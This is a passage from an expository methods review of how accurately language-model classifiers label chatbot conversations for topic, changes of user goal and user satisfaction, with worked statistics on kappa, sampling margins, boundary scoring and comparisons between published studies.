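Tamkin and colleagues also tested the whole system on chats whose topics they knew in advance. They wrote 20 broad categories, such as financial planning, and had Claude divide these into narrower subjects, write opening messages for each, and continue the conversations. This produced 19,476 chats spread evenly over 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered the chats without being given the categories. It was then given the list and assigned each cluster to the category that fitted best. It put 94% of the chats in the right category, compared with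 5% for random guessing, and accuracy was above 92% in every language.

This test doesn't require people to judge individual chats, and it can reveal errors that build up across steps, which the separate reviews would miss. It shows that little topic information is lost between the raw chat and the final category, at least when the topic is clear.

But the test was easier than labelling real chats in several ways. Claude wrote each chat to fit one category, so there were few of the mixed conversations that caused most of the problems in the summaries. The categories were equally common, whereas in a real log a large topic can absorb similar, smaller ones. Clio also runs on Claude models, and a chat that Claude writes about financial planning probably uses the words Claude associates with that topic. And the test gave Clio the correct list of categories, which it doesn't have in an ordinary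 run.

Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set of 19,488 chats, which covered 18 harmful or inappropriate topics. Tamkin and colleagues attributed the drop partly to Claude's reluctance to write and label such material, and partly to overlap between categories, which also occurs in real studies. For example, fringe conspiracy theories overlapped with pseudoscientific health advice.

Both sets of tests were about topics. In August 2026 Anthropic warned that the published accuracy figures apply only to facets describing what a conversation is about. The original tests did not cover facets that ask Claude to judge a model's behaviour or a user's emotional state, and Anthropic says nobody should cite the figures to support those. The 97% figure for cluster assignments is therefore not evidence that Claude accurately assigns conversations to a cluster called "user grows frustrated with repeated errors".

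### Results from other studies

OpenAI's researchers tested their prompts on public WildChat messages instead of ChatGPT's own traffic. The critical blog post *How People Use ChatGPT* reports a sample of 149 conversations and a kappa of 0.46 for agreement between human annotators on topic. That level of agreement is at least as much a reason to doubt the human labels as the model's, although the blogger cites it as a reason to doubt the model's.

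Wan and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels for Bing Copilot conversations with the consensus of human annotators. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), who later adapted the prompts for *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, report the kappas as 0.57 for intent and 0.70 for subject area. They cite these figures as support for their own labels, but the figures are only indirect evidence about their classifier because they used GPT-4o-mini with modified prompts.

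| Study | What people labelled | Categories | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How People Use ChatGPT*, on OpenAI's prompts | 149 WildChat conversations | 24 topics | Between people: kappa 0.46 |
| Wan and colleagues | Bing Copilot conversations | About 10 intents and 25 subject areas | Model with human consensus: kappa 0.57 for intent, 0.70 for subject area |
| McNichols and colleagues | 154 new student messages, four annotators | 8 broad and 31 specific labels | Between people: kappa 0.578 broad, 0.538 specific. Model with people: 0.582 and 0.493 |
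| Li and colleagues | 1,600 first sessions, two annotators | 3 intents and a label for no real content | Between people: kappa 0.842. Classifier with final human label: 83.9%, or kappa of about 0.79 |

The table can't be used to rank the classifiers. A consensus label reduces the effect of individual annotators' mistakes, so a model will usually agree better with a consensus than with one person. A kappa of 0.70 with a consensus is therefore less of an advantage over StudyChat's 0.582 than it appears. The studies also differed in their questions and users.

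### Why scores fall as categories multiply

Every extra category adds boundaries where two labellers can disagree. For example, the museum applicant's first message fits two Writing topics, so each labeller could choose a different one.

Merging categories can never lower the raw rate of agreement, because two people who chose the same narrow category also chose the same broad one. Kappa can rise or fall, because merging also raises chance agreement. Suppose two people agree on 60 of 100 messages using a long list of categories, with chance agreement at 10%. Their kappa is (0.60 − 0.10) / 0.90 = 0.56. Merging the categories then raises chance agreement to 40%. If 25 of their 40 disagreements were between categories that are now merged, they agree on 85 messages and kappa rises to (0.85 − 0.40) / 0.60 = 0.75. If only five were, they agree on 65 and kappa falls to 0.42.

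The effect of merging labels therefore depends on where people disagree. In StudyChat, going from 31 labels to eight raised human agreement on the new messages only from 0.538 to 0.578, so many of the disagreements must have been between broad categories. OpenAI's seven groups may be more reliable than its 24 topics, which scored 0.46. But some awkward boundaries in its prompt, such as the one between a fact and a lesson, separate two published groups, so merging doesn't remove disagreements over them.

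The kind of label can affect a model's performance more than the number of labels it chooses from. In the study by Wan and colleagues, the model did better on subject areas than on intents, which are harder to read from the text, even though the list of subject areas was longer.

### What 149 conversations can establish

The blogger calls 149 conversations a tiny sample for validating labels on millions of messages. The number of messages in the log is beside the point. For a random sample, the margin of error depends almost entirely on the size of the sample:

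margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the measured accuracy and n is the number of labelled items. For an accuracy of 80% on 149 items, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 149), or about 6 points, so the true accuracy probably lies between 74% and 86%. The margin would be the same for a log of ten thousand messages or ten billion. Halving it takes four times as many items, or about 600. With the 1,600 sessions of Li and colleagues, the margin for their sample is below 2 points.

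A margin of 6 points is narrow enough to reveal that a classifier doesn't work, but too wide to choose between two prompts whose accuracy differs by 3 points or to confirm that a classifier is as good as it was last year.

The sample gives much less precise estimates for individual categories. With 24 topics, 149 conversations average about six per topic. If the classifier gets five of six right, its true accuracy on that topic could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Rare topics may not appear at all. In StudyChat, the model labelled 418 of the 16,851 messages Editing and 250 Off Topic, so a purely random sample of 154 would contain about four Editing messages and two Off Topic messages.

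This is why Li and colleagues sampled by category. An analyst who can collect only a few hundred human labels could draw most of the items at random and add extra items from the rare categories that the study is about. The analyst should record each item's chance of selection. A human-labelled random sample with known selection probabilities is called an audit sample, and the analyst can use it to correct the classifier's totals as well as to judge its accuracy.

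### From WildChat to private logs

The margin of error covers only random sampling error. It is valid only if the labelled items come from the log the analyst wants to describe. OpenAI took its labelled items from WildChat because its researchers did not read ChatGPT users' messages.

Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat with 2024 conversations from Bing Copilot, a mainstream service. Among people who used each service on no more than ten days, creative writing made up 21.6% of conversations in WildChat and 3.5% in Copilot. Programming made up 14.5% and 5.1%, and travel 0.6% and 3.2%. Overall, WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users, those active on at least 26 days in six months. WildChat's mix of subject areas had a Jensen–Shannon divergence (zero for identical distributions) of 0.28 from that of Copilot's occasional users and 0.19 from that of its heavy users.

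A classifier's accuracy can differ between two chat logs simply because they contain different mixes of requests. At the end of the period studied, requests to generate text made up 55.3% of WildChat conversations and 11.6% of Copilot's, while simple factual look-ups made up 16.6% and 49.2%. With invented accuracy rates of 95% on the text requests, 75% on the look-ups and 85% on everything else, a classifier would be right on 89% of WildChat conversations and 81% of Copilot's. An analyst who has results for each category can reweight them to match the private log's mix, but only if the categories appear in the test data. For example, requests to find a website made up 5.3% of Copilot conversations at the start of the period but hardly ever occur in WildChat.

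Reweighting also assumes the classifier does equally well on a given category in both places. That may be false, since a heavy user's request for a short story is likely to be longer and more explicit than a beginner's.

Hicke and Tomlinson also traced WildChat's late spikes in traffic to large numbers of prompts built from identical templates, for tasks such as translation or picking names out of text. Twenty near-copies of one prompt in a test sample provide an amount of evidence closer to that from one prompt than from twenty different ones. Hicke and Tomlinson avoided most of the templated prompts by using only conversations from before September 2024.

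The comparison shows that WildChat differs from Copilot, but it doesn't show how much WildChat differs from ChatGPT or Claude. Copilot was part of a search engine, so its many look-ups are unusual too. A language model labelled both sets of conversations, and its errors may account for some of the differences, but they are too large to ignore.

Anthropic avoided the problem for Clio's summaries by letting a few employees read real Claude conversations under strict privacy controls. A company that rules this out could ask a random sample of its users for permission to have people read and label some of their chats. The users who agree will not be typical either, but they at least use the product being studied.

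### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

None of these scores has a pass mark. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a yes-or-no test of whether a model represents the view of a group of human annotators at least as well as a member of the group does. The test needs at least three people to label the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen items.

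Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each label 100 messages. The test first sets Ana aside and counts, for each message, how many of the other two agree with her and how many agree with the model. Say the model does better on 18 messages, Ana does better on 12, and they tie on 70. Ties count for both, so the model is at least as good as Ana on 88% of messages and she is at least as good as the model on 82%. The test asks whether the model's share is significantly higher than Ana's share minus an allowance, ε, which reflects the fact that people cost more:

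model's share > person's share − ε

With ε at 0.1, the model beats Ana (p is about 0.002). The procedure then repeats the test with Ben set aside, and then with Chloe set aside, and adjusts for running three tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators, which here means two of the three.

The allowance, ε, can decide the outcome. With ε at zero, the same counts would not be significant (p is about 0.14), even though the model did better than Ana more often than she did better than the model. An analyst should therefore choose ε before seeing the results. A fail is also weak evidence against a model. If the model did better on 12 of 100 messages and Ana on 18, the gap of 6 points would be smaller than an allowance of 10 points (ε = 0.1). The model would still fail, because 100 messages are too few to rule out a gap larger than the allowance.

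Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one model passed with at least one prompt style. But the test is hard to use in large labelling projects because the same people have to label every item. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. Its method repeatedly draws a random set of items with at least three human labels each, replaces one label per item with the model's, and measures agreement before and after. In the default version, the model passes if the data rule out an increase in disagreement of more than 10%. For example, agreement may fall by at most 0.01 if human agreement is 0.9, and by at most 0.05 if it is 0.5.

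About 100 items were often enough for the test. With a standard prompt, models passed in 35% of 201 combinations across 20 datasets and 18 models. They passed in 47% with the best of five prompting techniques for each combination, but some of those passes were probably due to chance, because the best technique was chosen after the results were known. A newer model therefore still needs to be tested on the task at hand.

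Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that people have too little of a shared view for a model to preserve. OpenAI's topic labels meet this threshold, with human agreement of 0.46, but its interaction-quality labels do not, at 0.13.

Neither test can detect a mistake that the model and the annotators share, and kappa can't either. A classifier that passes can also still produce inaccurate totals. When several people divide the labelling, one person's habit of calling borderline messages "work" affects only that person's share and may offset a colleague's opposite habit. A classifier with the same habit applies it to all 100,000 messages in a month's sample.

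## Labelling changes of goal within a conversation

A label for change of goal depends on at least two messages, so a mistake about either can produce a false label. A classifier that is accurate enough to count topics may therefore be too inaccurate to count changes of goal.

### What counts as a change of goal

A workable definition of a goal change is a request for a different result from the one the user has been working towards. In a correction, the user asks for the same result again because the reply fell short. In a refinement, they add or change a requirement, and in a follow-up, they ask about the reply or build on it while still wanting the same result.

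A change of topic often brings a new goal, but not always. Someone writing a pub quiz might ask for a question about Rome and then one about football, still with the goal of writing the quiz. The goal can also change within a topic, as when someone asks what a program does and then asks for tests for it.

A longer version of the museum applicant's chat contains every case:

| User's message | Label | Change of goal? |
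|---|---|---|
| 1. "Cut this cover letter to one page." | First request | Not applicable |
| 2. "You lost the line about speaking Spanish." | Correction | No |
| 3. "Make it a bit less formal too." | Refinement | No |
| 4. "Why did you leave out my internship?" | Follow-up | No |
| 5. "What salary should I ask for?" | New goal, same topic | Yes |
| 6. "How long do I roast a chicken?" | New goal, new topic | Yes |

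The fourth message might be a polite correction, but that doesn't affect the count of changes. The fifth counts as a change only because this definition is based on the result requested rather than the user's wider plan, which a classifier can only guess at.

Published definitions differ on this point. The labelling prompt in *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) has separate categories for rejecting an answer, refining a question and pivoting. A pivot must be an abrupt move to something unrelated, so the salary question would probably not qualify. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) builds test conversations from three kinds of step, in which the user reveals a detail of the task, revises a detail, or switches to a different function. A switch of function can stay on the same topic, so it is closer to a change of goal than a pivot is.

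The choice of categories can have a large effect on the results. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify user messages from WildChat's multi-turn conversations. It labelled 40.4% of them as new requests, or 55% if each chat's opening message is excluded from the total. But this category included substantial rewordings of the original request, and there was no category for follow-ups that build on a good answer. *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) added a category for messages that extend or deepen the earlier task. In its own dataset, 57.0% of user messages fell into that category, and only 12.5% were completely new requests.

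The two datasets contain different people and tasks, which may explain part of the gap. However, *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) used a similar set of categories on WildChat itself and found a completely new request in only 14.2% of conversations. The 14.2% is a share of conversations and the 40.4% is a share of messages, so the effect of the definition can't be calculated exactly.

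### Comparing neighbours or marking boundaries

One way to detect a change of goal is to have the classifier label the intent of each user message. The analyst then records a change wherever two consecutive labels differ. This misses any change within a category, such as a move from a cover letter to a poem when both count as Doing. Alternatively, the classifier can read two consecutive messages and label the relationship between them.

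*ThoughtTrace* used the second version, giving GPT-5.4 only the current message and the user's previous one. The task is simple and easy to check by hand, but the input leaves out the reply in between and anything earlier. If the museum applicant asked about salary and then went back to the letter, the return would look like a new request.

The other method is to give the model the whole conversation and ask where one goal ends and the next begins. *S3-DST* (Das, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposed an early version in which the model divides a conversation into segments and labels them in one step. *Mind the Goal* (Piskala, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses one prompt per conversation and requires the model to say whether each turn starts a new goal. Its method assumes that each goal occupies an unbroken run of turns, so a user who returns to the letter after asking about salary is counted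 as having three goals instead of two.

A simple rule can also divide conversations, without a language model. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) covers more than 1.1 million prompts from 2,626 people in the United States who used ChatGPT or Gemini. Its rule keeps consecutive prompts together if they share uncommon words and starts a new segment at a longer prompt that shares none. This produced about 395,000 segments. The rule always divides the same text in the same way, but it detects changes of vocabulary rather than goal, so it would probably keep a request to explain a program and a request to test it in one segment.

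### Scoring the boundaries

Accuracy per turn is the wrong measure for either method, because in most places where a goal could change, it doesn't. Suppose a chat has ten user messages, with nine gaps between them where the goal could change, and it changes once, between the fifth and sixth messages. A classifier that never reports a change is right about eight of the nine gaps, or 89%. A classifier that finds the change but places it one message late is wrong about two gaps and scores 78%, although it is far more useful.

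Fournier (2013), in *Evaluating Text Segmentation using Boundary Edit Distance*, proposed a measure called boundary similarity, or B. It ignores the gaps that both labellers left unmarked:

B = 1 − (misses + near-miss penalties) / (matches + near misses + misses)

A miss is a boundary that only one labeller marked. In Fournier's worked examples, a boundary that is one place off is penalised 0.5. Under B, the classifier that never reports a change scores 0, and the one that is slightly late scores 0.5. B can also replace raw agreement in a kappa-style formula that corrects for chance.

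Credit for near misses makes sense when goals shift gradually, or when a message such as "great, one more thing" could belong to either side of the boundary. When the change is clear, such as a move from salaries to roast chicken, an analyst can reasonably count a late boundary as a miss.

B is undefined for a chat in which neither labeller marked a boundary, because the formula divides by zero. Pooling the boundaries from all chats before calculating B avoids this problem, but a chat with no marked boundaries still adds nothing to the score. The analyst should therefore also report the share of chats with a constant goal in which the classifier finds a change.

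A method can also score well just by marking about the right number of boundaries. *When F1 Fails* (Coen, 2025) tested this with F1, which combines precision and sensitivity, and accepted boundaries up to one place off. Boundaries placed at random, but in the correct number for each conversation, scored between 0.53 and 0.68 on three datasets. On one of them, the random boundaries scored 0.66 and TextTiling, an established method based on vocabulary, scored 0.63. TextTiling had marked 1.84 times as many boundaries as the human annotators. Coen recommends reporting this ratio alongside F1, together with purity, which is high when each predicted segment falls mostly within one true segment, and coverage, which is high when each true segment stays mostly in one piece.

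Language models have detected changes of topic well in some tests and poorly in others. In *Beyond Continuity*, Sinha, Steck and colleagues (2026) joined the openings of unrelated conversations, so they knew where each switch occurred, and asked ten models whether each message refined the current topic or pivoted to a new one. The best model on question-and-answer conversations, OpenAI's o3, had an F1 for pivots of 0.97 on those conversations but only 0.76 on casual chats. GPT-4o scored 0.70 for pivots and 0.94 for refinements on question-and-answer conversations, and 0.62 and 0.89 on casual chats. Refinements were much more common, so a single accuracy figure would have hidden its weakness on pivots. Most models also did worse when the switch came later in the conversation.

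The models in that test date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well do better. But artificial joins between unrelated chats are easier to define than real changes of goal, and they include no cases like the salary question.

### How small errors become false changes

Suppose a classifier gives each message in a five-turn chat an intent, is right 85% of the time, and makes its errors independently. This is slightly better than the 83.9% that the classifier in the Agnes AI experiment achieved on whole sessions. If the user wants the same thing throughout, the chat will appear constant only if all five labels are right. (The chance that all five are wrong in the same way is negligible.) The probability of at least one false change is therefore:

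1 − 0.85^5 = 1 − 0.444 = 0.556, or about 56%

Now suppose that 20% of five-turn chats really do change goal and that the classifier catches all of them. The share it reports as changing is:

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.556 = 0.645, or about 65%

The reported figure is more than three times the true one, and about 69% of the chats counted in it contain no change of goal. The classifier would need to label about 99% of messages correctly to wrongly report a change in fewer than 5% of five-turn chats where the goal stays the same.

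In a five-message chat, a classifier that answers a yes-or-no question about each message after the first makes four decisions instead of five, which lowers the false-change rate to 48%. The rate rises with chat length, reaching 80% when a classifier labels the intent of each of ten messages. Users of a product with longer conversations would therefore seem less consistent even if they changed goal no more often.

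Real errors are rarely independent, and this usually lowers the figure. If a classifier mistakes a request for editing for a request for advice, it may make the same mistake on all five messages, so every label is wrong but there is no false change. Errors may also be concentrated in difficult chats. If the classifier is always right on 75% of chats and right on 40% of messages in the others, its overall accuracy is still 85%, but at most 25% of constant chats can show a false change. With the same 20% of true changes, the reported share would be at most 40%, which is still up to double the true share. An analyst has to measure the false-change rate on whole chats because it can't be calculated from accuracy per message.

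Labelling all the turns together helps because the model can apply one interpretation to the whole conversation. If the fifth message shows that the user wanted a rewritten email all along, the model can label the first four accordingly. But a model that tends to interpret conversations consistently may also miss real changes of goal. Reference labels should therefore cover enough chats with changes to measure sensitivity as well as false alarms.

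Taking a majority vote among several models can also reduce errors. If three models were each right 85% of the time and made independent mistakes, the majority would be right about 94% of the time, and the false-change rate for five labels would fall from 56% to about 27%. Models tend to mislabel the same messages, so the actual improvement is likely to be smaller.

### Evidence from real users

Piskala and colleagues combined joint labelling with a vote of three models to label about 10,000 conversations with AIDA, a workplace assistant that answers employees' questions about matters such as leave and expenses. Human experts following the same written guidelines disagreed with the models on the division into goals or the quality of a reply in 13% of conversations. Disagreement about goals alone can't have exceeded 13%, which is encouraging, but the paper doesn't give a separate figure or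 the number of conversations the experts checked. Workplace questions also tend to have clearer boundaries than open-ended chats.

Errors in these boundaries would affect the study's main result, the share of goals that AIDA fulfilled. A goal counts as fulfilled only if every reply within it is good. If AIDA fails to answer a question and then succeeds when the employee rewords it, the two attempts should count as one failed goal. A false boundary between them would produce one failed goal and one fulfilled goal, making the chatbot look better than it is.

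Experts judged the conversations in that study, and nobody asked the employees what their goals had been. In *On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development*, Wittig, Mailach and colleagues (2026) analysed how 64 computer science students used a GPT-4 chatbot during a four-month web development project. These students did state their goals, but only before each conversation, when they chose an intention such as generating code or debugging. They could not change it without starting a new conversation. Two of the researchers later read 135 of the conversations and labelled each prompt with the intention that fitted it best.

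Every prompt matched the student's stated intention in only 38.5% of the conversations. In about 26%, the first prompt already didn't match, so that mismatch can't have been a change of goal within the conversation. Those students may have chosen the wrong option, or the researchers may have read the prompt differently. In the remaining 36% or so, the first prompt matched but a later one didn't. Some of these mismatches may also be differences in interpretation, but others look like real changes of goal, as when a student who had asked for code began asking about the programming language.

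These results show that an intention stated at the start of a conversation is a poor reference label for the rest of it. However, the students reported only what they wanted, and never reported a change of goal. People labelled the prompts, so the results also do not test a language-model classifier.

*OnGoal* (Coscia, Guo and colleagues, 2025) showed users a model's record of their goals as they chatted. After each message, GPT-4o inferred the user's goals and compared them with the existing list. It could combine similar goals, replace an old goal with a new or contradictory one, or keep both. It then judged whether the chatbot's reply had met each goal. The definition of a goal was broad enough to include "You should make the story happy", which would count as a refinement in the museum applicant's chat.

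Twenty people tried the system on a writing task, ten of them with all its features. Those ten rated the accuracy of the inferred goals at 4.1 out of 5 on average, the merging at 4.0, and the judgement of the replies at 2.9. The ratings come from the users themselves, which is rare in this field. But the researchers had set the six main goals of the task in advance, and an overall rating out of 5 doesn't show how many changes of goal the system missed or wrongly reported.

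*ThoughtTrace* comes closest to a first-party record of changing goals. Its 1,058 participants chose their own tasks and could write down privately why they sent each message. Three leading models tried to infer these reasons from the conversation, and another language model scored their guesses for similarity to what the users had written. The average score was 2.93 out of 5, where 3 means that a guess captured part of the reason but not its core.

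The dataset's labels for new requests came from the messages alone, without the users' reasons. To check a goal-change classifier, an analyst could have annotators mark the changes once with those reasons visible and once without. Asking users to explain themselves may alter how they chat, but this comparison would still be a better test than agreement between outsiders.

### Goals that continue in another conversation

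A user may work on one job application over several weeks and many separate chats. A method that treats the first message of every conversation as a new goal will count the same application again each time the user starts a new chat about it. To avoid this, an analyst needs records that link a user's conversations, and the classifier must compare each new request with earlier chats as well as the previous message.

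The available evidence describes populations rather than individual goals. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* found that the share of simple look-ups among Bing Copilot tasks fell by about 13 percentage points between the first and last ten days of the study, while the share of requests to generate text nearly doubled. Existing users may have begun to want different things, or new users may have arrived with different needs. Even a change in one person's mix of tasks wouldn't show that they had abandoned a goal, since they might have finished it.

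## Labelling satisfaction from what users write

A user who asks for the same thing twice probably didn't get it the first time. Repeated requests are one of the few traces that satisfaction or dissatisfaction leaves in a chat log. A classifier can read these traces, but every one of them has more than one explanation:

| What the user does | Usual interpretation | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
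| Says thanks | The reply helped | The user is polite, or is giving up |
| Complains | The reply was bad | The user wanted something no chatbot could do |
| Asks for a revision | The reply fell short | The draft was good enough to be worth polishing |
| Rephrases the request | The reply missed the point | The user has worked out what they want |
| Asks a follow-up question | The reply was useful | The reply was unclear |
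| Writes nothing more | The user got what they needed | The user gave up or was interrupted |

*Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models* (Lin, Neville and colleagues, 2024) treats follow-up questions as a possible sign of satisfaction and repeated rephrasing as a possible sign of dissatisfaction. To tell a follow-up question from a rephrasing, a classifier has to decide whether the user still wants the same thing, so if it misjudges the user's goal, it may also mislabel their satisfaction.

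### Most chats contain no signal

Users' silence is the biggest problem because it is so common. Someone who asks how long to roast a chicken may close the window without comment whether the answer was good or useless, and the two logs look alike.

*WildFeedback* used GPT-4o to search 148,715 multi-turn WildChat conversations for messages that expressed satisfaction or dissatisfaction. The model found dissatisfaction in 13,582 conversations and satisfaction in 5,447. These add up to 12.8% of the total, but the share with either signal is lower if some conversations contained both. The search excluded chats with a single request, which can't contain a reaction to the reply.

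The model also missed about half of the dissatisfaction that human annotators saw in a test sample, so the true share may be higher. But even if twice as many conversations contained dissatisfaction, nearly four in five would still have no signal. A satisfaction rate based on text therefore describes a minority of chats. Users who comment on a reply may also feel differently from those who leave without commenting.

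Lin and colleagues counted expressions of gratitude and negative comments in a week of conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, and compared them with clicks on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users gave more of their positive feedback through the buttons and more of their negative feedback in writing. A company could therefore make the same product look better or worse by choosing whether to count clicks or written comments.

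### Learning a rubric from thumbs-up and thumbs-down

The simplest method is to show a language model the conversation and ask how satisfied the user was. This requires no labelled data, but it gives the model no criteria for recognising satisfaction, which users of a booking service may show differently from users of a general chatbot.

Lin and colleagues proposed a method called SPUR, which learns the signs from conversations that users have already rated. It has three steps:

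1. GPT-4 reads each rated conversation together with its thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and lists up to three ways in which the user expressed satisfaction or dissatisfaction.
2. GPT-4 condenses these observations into a rubric of ten signs of satisfaction, and does the same for dissatisfaction. There are too many observations for one prompt, so it works in batches and carries the latest rubric forward into the next batch.
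3. For a new conversation, GPT-4 decides whether each of the 20 signs is present. If so, it scores the sign's likely effect on overall satisfaction from 1 to 10, and if not, the sign scores 0. The final score is the total for satisfaction minus the total for dissatisfaction.

For the museum applicant, GPT-4 might give 6 points for the complaint about the missing line on Spanish and 4 for "ok thanks". The final score would be 4 − 6 = −2, or mildly dissatisfied. An analyst who disagrees can see how each sign affected the score, whereas a bare "2 out of 5" is hard to dispute.

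SPUR learned from about 400 rated Copilot conversations and had a weighted F1 of 75.4, compared with 68.3 for asking GPT-4 directly. (Weighted F1 averages the F1 for each label, giving common labels more weight.) Adding two labelled examples to the direct prompt reduced its score to 61.9, apparently because the examples biased the model's decisions. A simple regression on embeddings scored 73.3 without a rubric, so the rubric's main advantage over the regression was that people could read it.

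A rubric learned on one product also transfers badly to others. Lin and colleagues applied the Copilot rubric to three sets of conversations about bookings, information requests and film recommendations. Learning a new rubric for each set improved F1 by 13% on average. Inaccurate information caused much of the dissatisfaction with Copilot, while users of one booking service were more often unhappy about having to settle for an option they liked less.

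### WildFeedback's 18 signs

*WildFeedback* adapted SPUR's rubrics for WildChat and applied them to single messages instead of whole conversations. It uses nine signs of satisfaction, including gratitude, praise, humour and sharing personal details, and nine of dissatisfaction, including factual errors, insufficient detail, complaints about style and requests for revision.

The last of these has a large effect on the totals. "Revise it" counts as dissatisfaction, so the museum applicant's "Make it a bit less formal too" probably would as well, although many people ask for small changes to a draft they like. Counting such requests suits the original purpose of finding replies that could be improved and using them to train better models, but it is less suitable for measuring how many users are unhappy. The model flagged 27,711 messages as dissatisfied and 8,186 as satisfied. Moving ordinary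 refinements out of the first group would lower the ratio of dissatisfied to satisfied messages.

### Combining many narrow questions

In the methods above, a language model judges satisfaction directly. *LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) instead asks the model nine questions about each conversation and trains a second, much smaller model to predict satisfaction from the answers. One question is about overall satisfaction, and the other eight are about narrower qualities, such as whether the replies were natural, concise and supported by suitable citations.

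Each answer is a score, usually from 1 to 4. The method records the probability the language model assigns to each possible score, so it can distinguish a near-certain 3 from an uncertain one. A small neural network then learns to predict people's scores from these probabilities. Some of the network's parameters are shared by everyone and others are specific to each person, because people use the scale differently.

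The researchers trained the network on 741 human ratings of artificial conversations about Microsoft's Azure cloud service. They tested it on 223 real conversations, rated by the paid annotators who had taken part in them. The language model's direct answer about satisfaction was less accurate than giving every conversation the average training score, which produced a typical error (root mean squared error) of 0.82 points. The direct answer had an error of 0.90 when the researchers used the model's average score and 1.19 when they used its most likely score. Combining the answers to all nine questions reduced the error to 0.42, but it rose to 0.60 without the settings for individual people.

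The improvement may be smaller than this suggests, because the combined predictions had a correlation of only 0.35 with the ratings. The results on artificial conversations are especially hard to reconcile, because a correlation of 0.40 should limit the reduction in error to about 8% compared with a constant guess, yet the reported error fell by half. The correlation is safer to rely on, and it still improved on the 0.14 for the direct question.

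This test used GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, and SPUR's results date from 2024. They explain why researchers moved away from asking one broad question, but they don't show how well a current model would answer it.

### PRAISE and later comparisons

In *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) introduced PRAISE, a method that uses language models only during training. GPT-4 proposes signs of satisfaction, such as "User thanks for solving problem quickly", and a cheaper model writes five messages that a user might send for each sign. An embedding model measures how similar each real message is to these examples. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, uses the similarities to predict whether the user is satisfied, neutral or dissatisfied. The method keeps the signs that improve its predictions, and GPT-4 proposes more, for up to 50 rounds.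 Labelling new messages requires only embeddings and the regression, so it is cheap to run on millions of chats.

Kim and colleagues compared PRAISE with SPUR on the same three collections that Lin and colleagues had used. MWOZ and SGD contain bookings and requests for information, and ReDial contains film recommendations. The F1 scores from the two papers give SPUR very different reputations:

| Collection | 2024 test: GPT-4 asked directly | 2024 test: SPUR | 2025 test: GPT-4 with three examples | 2025 test: SPUR | 2025 test: PRAISE |
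|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MWOZ | 53.6 | 59.0 | 43.8 | 36.4 | 57.3 |
| SGD | 71.9 | 72.6 | 42.7 | 32.1 | 63.2 |
| ReDial | 57.0 | 66.3 | 45.1 | 42.3 | 63.9 |

SPUR performed better than direct questioning in its own paper but worse in a test a year later, in 2025. The later test labelled individual messages, whereas SPUR was designed for whole conversations. The test also included a neutral label, which SPUR doesn't have, so Kim and colleagues treated SPUR scores close to zero as neutral. They gave all three labels equal weight in F1, while Lin and colleagues gave more weight to the common ones. The comparison is good evidence against using SPUR unchanged on single messages, but weak evidence about how well it labels whole conversations.

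PRAISE can still mistake politeness for satisfaction. Kim and colleagues illustrate a prediction of satisfaction with a conversation in which the chatbot tells a user that the requested dates aren't available and offers to check others. The user declines and says thank you. All three signs behind the prediction concern thanks or acknowledging help, and none concerns whether the user got a booking.

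*CAUSE* uses language models to write alternative versions of conversations in which the user's satisfaction level is reversed. It describes the standard test collections for task-based chatbots as heavily skewed towards satisfied users, so a method can do well on them without being good at finding dissatisfied ones.

Newer results also suggest that the best method depends on the purpose. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers on 6,474 replies that the users themselves had rated. A SPUR-style classifier's scores correlated less with the ratings than those from asking a model directly (0.13 against 0.19), but it was better at finding dissatisfied users (F1 of 0.30 against 0.17). Its lower correlation is partly due to the test's design, because it could give only two scores while users could give five.

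### OpenAI's interaction-quality label

OpenAI's classifiers for topic and intent use only the current message and earlier ones. According to Solveo's *How People Actually Use ChatGPT?*, the classifier for interaction quality uses the user's next message to label the interaction Good, Bad or Unknown.

By mid-2025, Good interactions were more than four times as common as Bad ones, as summarised in eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). The ratio was about seven to one for self-expression and two to one for technical help. The chatbot may have been worse at technical help, but programmers also have a reason to report failures because they need working code, and people who confide in the chatbot may be more likely to thank it.

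These ratios are fragile because they leave out the Unknown interactions. In a hypothetical log of 1,000 interactions, 160 are Good, 40 are Bad and 800 are Unknown, so the ratio of Good to Bad is four to one. If a tenth of the Unknown users were unhappy, there would be 120 bad interactions and the ratio would fall to four to three.

*WildFeedback*, by contrast, found about two and a half times as many conversations with dissatisfaction as with satisfaction. It covers different users and older chatbots, counts conversations rather than messages, and treats requests for revision as complaints. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap, so neither ratio is a reliable estimate of how many chatbot users are satisfied.

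OpenAI's researchers compared their satisfaction label with direct feedback from users. Messages asking for information or advice receive higher ratings on both measures, according to a passage of their paper quoted in National Review. This supports using the label to compare kinds of message. It doesn't establish that the classifier is right about individual messages, because two measures can rank the same group higher while disagreeing about many of its members.

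The check against human readers is less encouraging. Kappa between annotators for interaction quality was only 0.13 on the 149 WildChat test conversations, according to the critical blog post *How People Use ChatGPT*. If nearly all their labels were Unknown, the annotators could still have agreed on about 90% of conversations, but mainly that the conversations gave no sign of quality.

Annotators in the *WildFeedback* study did much better, with a kappa of 0.541 on dissatisfaction. They had a list of specific signs to look for, which may have helped, although the conversations were also different.

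### Agreeing with the model more than with each other

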